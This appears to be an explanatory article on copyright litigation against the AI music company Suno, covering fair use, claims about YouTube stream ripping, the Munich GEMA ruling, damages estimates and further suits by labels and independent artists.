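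Suno argues that any copying took place where the public never heard it, to make a new product. Courts call a use "transformative" if it gives the work a new purpose. William Alsup, the judge in *Bartz*, called Anthropic's training "spectacularly" transformative because what its model Claude wrote didn't resemble the books, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. The majors reply that Suno copied music to sell music. They can cite a 2023 Supreme Court decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed Warhol's portrait of Prince to a magazine. Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph, and the court held that both pictures served largely the same purpose, to illustrate an article about Prince.

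The nature of the work favours the major labels, since copyright protects creative works more strongly than factual ones. But this factor rarely decides a case, and Anthropic won on training even though it counted against the company.

The amount copied also favours the plaintiffs, because Suno took whole recordings. Suno can answer that a model learns little about how songs develop from a few seconds of each, and that what matters is how much of the original reaches the public. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed Google to scan entire books for its search service, partly because users saw only short extracts. Suno's answer is much weaker if its models can reproduce the songs they were trained on.

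The majors have some evidence of this, but it may not help them much. They own recordings, while the songs usually belong to someone else. In 2024 they pointed to Suno's version of "Johnny B. Goode". Suno replied that many artists have recorded it and that the song belongs to two companies that weren't suing, according to Crowell & Moring's *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits*. Since imitating a recording is legal in America, a generated track with Chuck Berry's tune may infringe the song without infringing his record. The majors have therefore built their case on the copies Suno made for training.

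### Market harm

The majors mainly argue that Suno's songs replace the recordings it was trained on. The broad version of this argument, which lawyers call "dilution", is that millions of AI songs together compete with a record for plays and royalties, even if none of them copies it. The majors wrote in 2024 that AI songs would "substantially dilute" the royalty pools that pay artists.

Alsup rejected this kind of argument in *Bartz*, writing that the Copyright Act doesn't exist "to protect authors against competition". Vince Chhabria, the judge in *Kadrey*, found it persuasive but ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm. National Law Review's *Universal Music Group May Have Admitted "Dilution" Theory in Copyright Infringement Case* (2026) stresses that Chhabria's comments set no precedent. The article, by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress,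 doesn't mention that the same is true of Alsup's ruling.

Dilution seems more plausible for music than for most books. A reader who wants a particular biography won't accept a generated one, but someone playing quiet piano music while working may not care who made it.

The best evidence against the majors comes from Universal. On 6 March 2026 its chief digital officer, Michael Nash, told investors there was "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue for UMG". He said real listeners' consumption of AI music was below 0.5% of the total. Four days later he told a London conference that people had "massively over-extrapolated" the risk from a few anecdotes. Suno's lawyers read his remarks to the court on 12 March. Universal called them irrelevant and asked the magistrate judge, Paul Levenson, to stop Suno from seeking the data behind them, but he refused.

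Nash's remarks are damaging because companies can get into legal trouble for misleading investors and because Deezer's figures on genuine plays support him. In their second lawsuit, the major labels cite a different Deezer figure, that over half of new uploads in July were AI tracks, but tracks that nobody plays don't reduce anyone's income.

Still, Nash was talking about the revenue of the world's largest record company, much of which comes from stars and old hits. Fair use also depends on the potential market, and courts ask what would happen if many companies did what Suno did. The damage could be small today and large in five years. It could also fall mainly on session players and composers of stock music, who aren't plaintiffs in this case.

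The major labels quoted Antonio Rodriguez, an early investor in Suno, in their first complaint. He told Rolling Stone in 2024 that he probably wouldn't have invested if the company had started with label deals, because it needed to build the product "without the constraints". His remark isn't evidence of lost sales, but it suggests that Suno's backers knew about licensing and preferred to do without it. That could matter more for damages, which rise if Suno knowingly broke the law.

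It also supports the majors' other theory of harm, that Suno deprived them of licence fees. The majors already license whole catalogues to streaming services, fitness apps and games, and now to AI companies. But the theory is circular, because Suno owed a fee only if the law required a licence, which is what the court has to decide. Both California judges rejected the theory in cases about books.

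Each licence Suno signs could strengthen the theory by making it easier to show that a market for training data exists. Universal and Sony asked for documents about how Suno planned to change its business after the Warner deal. Levenson refused the request in April 2026, saying that settlements have "little persuasive bearing" on whether such a market exists. The two labels objected that the deal was "a forward-looking commercial arrangement". Shulman describes it in much the same way in public, but in court Suno benefits if the judge treats it as a legal settlement.

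### Stream ripping

Universal and Sony also accuse Suno of stream ripping, saving audio from a streaming site as a file, often by getting round technical protection. YouTube's protection is a "rolling cipher", a small coding puzzle that YouTube keeps changing. The viewer's browser has to solve it before the site sends the audio. A program like yt-dlp solves the puzzle and saves the file.

US law has separate rules for controls on access to a work and controls on copying it. Section 1201(a) of the Copyright Act makes it illegal to bypass an access control. For copy controls, the law bans only the trade in tools that defeat them, and leaves the copying to ordinary copyright law, including fair use. Suno argues that the majors are "conflating" the two, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels' Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025). Anyone can play a YouTube video, so on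 this view the cipher only stops people from keeping a copy. The majors can reply that the cipher controls access to the audio file, which YouTube never offers to the public.

Saylor allowed the claim in August 2026, calling it "plausible", but said he would need to know more about how the cipher and Suno's tools work. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) explains why the majors spent almost a year trying to add it. Alsup had approved Anthropic's training but not its library of pirated books, and Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. If Suno obtained its recordings unlawfully, the majors can argue that Suno is in the same position as Anthropic, even if training is fair use.

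Suno also argues that Universal and Sony have no standing to bring this claim, meaning no right to sue over it. This defence doesn't affect their claims for copyright infringement.

### The second suit and v6

On 18 August Saylor refused to add the 61,026 recordings, because adding them so late would cause "complexity and delay". He suggested a separate case. In June a judge in New York had turned down a similar request from Sony in its lawsuit against Udio, and Sony had quickly filed a second suit there.

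Universal and Sony filed a second suit against Suno in Boston on 18 September, nine days after Suno released v6. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that they listed 60,202 recordings and repeated the stream-ripping claim. According to Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026), they also argued that Suno found a "roundabout way" to train v6 on unlicensed music.

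The major labels allege that Suno trained its old models on unlicensed recordings, then trained v6 on data from people who used those models to make songs. They say this "launders" the infringement and call v6 the "fruit of the poisonous tree", according to 葉 (2026), in *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」*. Suno replied that it trained v6 on its partners' licensed music, interactions with its community and what its team had learned, and that the aim was not to imitate anyone's work.

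"Fruit of the poisonous tree" is a criminal-law rule that stops prosecutors from using evidence that police found through an illegal search. Copyright law has no such rule. If an old Suno model learned from a Universal recording and then produced an original song, that song isn't a copy of the recording, and training v6 on the song wouldn't copy the recording either. The major labels would have a much stronger case if they could show that the old models' songs contained recognisable pieces of their records, or that Suno's engineers used the original files again to build v6.

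It is unclear whether Suno trained v6 on old songs, though records of the training would show this. Suno told Music Business Worldwide that "user data" meant only people's preferences between songs, but Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026) reports that it has also said users' creations were part of the training. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* notes that Suno's terms of service give it a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to use what people upload and generate, including to improve its models. Users can't give Suno rights that belong to a record company, so the terms wouldn't protect it against Universal and Sony.

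In its answer of 20 October, Suno relied mainly on fair use. It also accused the major labels of copyright misuse, saying they were using their rights to extend a monopoly over music. Ten days later it asked Saylor to pause the new case until he had ruled on fair use in the old one, since the two involve the same facts and defences. The request is reasonable, and Saylor had said in August that he might pause a second case. A pause would also suit Suno by delaying the larger claim.

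A ruling on fair use is very unlikely before the second half of 2027. The deadline for requesting summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, was 8 January 2027, then 9 April. On 30 October Saylor moved it to 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The parties must first finish gathering evidence on stream ripping and exchange expert reports, and Saylor will then need time to read the arguments.

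### What Suno could owe

American copyright owners can ask for statutory damages, a sum for each work that doesn't depend on proving a loss. The normal range is $750 to $30,000, and the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the second suit, that gives:

60,202 × $750 ≈ $45 million

60,202 × $150,000 ≈ $9 billion

The 560 recordings in the first suit could add up to $84 million. For stream ripping the law allows up to $2,500 per violation, as Begeek notes. If Suno got round the cipher once for each recording, that would add at most:

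60,202 × $2,500 ≈ $151 million

The $9 billion total assumes that a jury would find every infringement wilful and award the maximum for each. Suno can argue that it honestly believed its training was fair use, and no court had ruled on training a generative model when Suno began its training. The total is also well above Suno's $5.4 billion valuation, so Universal and Sony could never collect all of it, and it is mainly useful for pressing Suno to settle.

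Suno could owe less than the $45 million minimum, or far more. It would owe nothing if training was fair use and the stream-ripping claim fails. The minimum would also fall if the majors can't prove they own some of the recordings, or if the court counts a whole album as one work, as some courts do. But Universal and Sony say they found millions of matches. If they sued successfully over another million recordings, the minimum for those alone would be $750 million.

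Two past cases give a sense of amounts between the extremes. In 2009 a Boston jury ordered a student, Joel Tenenbaum, to pay $22,500 for each of 30 songs he had shared online. Anthropic's settlement came to about $3,000 a book. Applied to the second suit, those rates would give:

60,202 × $22,500 ≈ $1.35 billion

60,202 × $3,000 ≈ $181 million

Neither case closely matches Suno's. A jury might be harsher on a rich company than on a student, or it might hesitate to multiply such an award by 60,000. Anthropic paid to settle claims over pirated copies after winning on the training claims, whereas the Boston court hasn't yet decided either issue in Suno's case.

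### GEMA v. Suno

The Munich Regional Court has already decided a smaller case. GEMA, the German royalty society, sued Suno in January 2025 over six songs: "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Big in Japan", "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young", "Rasputin" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". It sued on behalf of the composers, so the case concerned the music and not the recordings or the lyrics. The court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 31 July 2026.

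Suno didn't dispute that it had trained its v3.5 and v4 models on the songs, or that it had ripped them from YouTube. GEMA gave the models each song's title and lyrics and a musical style, without describing the melody, harmony or rhythm. It entered each prompt between four and 176 times and presented the closest results. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court found the matches too long and complex to be chance. The judges concluded that the models had memorised the songs.

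During training, Suno linked each recording to its title, genre and lyrics, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The model learned which sounds were likely to follow given those details. GEMA typed in nearly the same details, so the most likely sounds were those of the original song. All six songs are also famous enough to appear on YouTube many times, and models tend to memorise material that is repeated in their training data.

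Suno argued that GEMA was responsible for the results because its prompts had left the model so few choices. The argument has some merit, since few Suno users enter a song's complete lyrics, as GEMA did with "Rasputin". The test therefore shows very little about how often ordinary Suno songs copy existing ones, but it does show that the models could reproduce melodies that were not in the prompts. That was enough for the court, which called the prompts "simple" and "open-ended" and held Suno responsible because it had chosen the data and designed the models. Morrison Foerster expects the repeated prompting to be a main issue in any appeal.

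The court ordered Suno to stop using the six songs and to disclose the extent of its infringement. Suno must also disclose the revenue involved, according to DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026). It owes damages, but the court hasn't yet set the amount. In GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, its lawyer Kai Welp said that AI systems were storing "significant quantities of almost complete works" and that recent research suggested this was "just the tip of the iceberg". The case can't prove a claim that broad, because it covered only six very well-known songs.

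The judgment isn't final, and in August Suno said it was considering an appeal. Suno retired both models in September, so the order matters more for the money and the precedent than for how its service works today.

### Why German law can give a different result

European law has a fixed list of exceptions to copyright, so a German judge can't simply ask whether a use is fair. Copying without permission must fall under one of the exceptions. Suno relied on the one for text and data mining, which allows copying to extract information such as patterns and trends.

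The court accepted that this exception can cover the copies a company makes while preparing and analysing training data. It doesn't cover a model that has memorised the work, because the model keeps the song itself and not just information about it. The exception also requires lawful access, and the court held that Suno had lost it by getting round YouTube's cipher. Saylor has yet to decide whether getting round the cipher was illegal in the United States.

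The cases also involve different types of copyright. GEMA owns rights in compositions, so a generated song with the same melody is strong evidence of infringement. Universal and Sony are suing over recordings, so the same song would be much weaker evidence in their Boston case. It could still undermine Suno's claim that its models only learn general patterns.

The Munich court also applied US fair use rules to the training that had taken place in the United States, and found that all four factors weighed against Suno. It distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because nobody in those cases had shown outputs that closely resembled the originals. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) explains that the judges took their power to rule on the US training from a German law for royalty societies, which a record company couldn't use. The order also forbids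 Suno to train on the six songs in the United States.

None of this binds Saylor, though Universal and Sony could cite it as an example of how a court reasoned from similar facts. The law isn't settled in Europe either. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg held that the data mining exceptions may cover making a training dataset. London's High Court found no memorised copies in an image generator that Getty Images had sued over. A Hungarian case about Google's chatbot, now before the EU's highest court, could decide how far those exceptions reach. Koda, the Danish royalty society, is also suing Suno in Copenhagen.

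### Independent musicians and Round Hill

The majors' suits cover only their own recordings, so independent musicians have brought others. The country singer Anthony Justice and his label, 5th Wheel Records, filed *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) as a proposed class action for everyone in the same position. Another group sued in Chicago that October, arguing in Loevy & Loevy's *Woulard v Suno Complaint* (2025) that Suno's growth comes "at the expense of independent artists" because AI tracks reduce the value of their work. Reuters has counted more than 1,800 artists behind class actions against Suno and Udio.

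Universal can hardly claim that AI songs have hurt its revenue, but an independent musician who lives on small commissions might be able to. However, American law generally allows statutory damages only if the owner registered the work with the Copyright Office before the infringement or within three months of releasing it. Record companies do this routinely, but many independents never register anything, so they would have to prove their actual losses, which is very hard to do for one song among tens of millions.

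Two smaller plaintiffs, the licensing platform Jamendo and the production duo The American Dollar, dropped their suits against Suno in August 2026.

Suno still faces new lawsuits. In November the owners of rights in Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music sued in California, and Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports that they also accuse Suno of copying the stars' voices and likenesses. Those accusations overlap with the claims in Jason Isbell's class action. Klein's *Eight Mile Style Adds 108 Tracks to Suno Suit, Calls Denials 'False'* (2026) reports that Eminem's publisher soon added 108 songs to its case, which is now worth up to $47.7 million.

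Round Hill Music, an American company that owns rights in more than 14,000 songs, sued Suno in California on 17 August 2026. Its catalogue includes "Total Eclipse of the Heart" and James Brown's "I Got You (I Feel Good)". It also sued Bright Data, an Israeli firm that it accuses of supplying the tools Suno used to scrape music and lyrics. Round Hill says the case could be worth $1 billion, but it has listed only 500 songs so far:

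500 × $150,000 = $75 million

To reach $1 billion, it would have to win the maximum on about 6,700 songs. It says it will add "potentially ten thousand or more".

Round Hill argues that Suno could have bought training data instead of scraping it, and names several companies that sell licences. One of its examples, PLAI, is weak because GEMA launched that dataset only in July 2026, years after Suno trained its first models.

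Round Hill also says it won't settle, and wants the court to seize or destroy every unauthorised copy of its songs, including any inside the models. Anthropic's settlement with the authors required it to destroy pirated files but not its models. Losing its old models would now do Suno little harm, since it has already retired them. If a court found that v6 also contained copies of Round Hill's songs, Suno could lose the models it currently sells.
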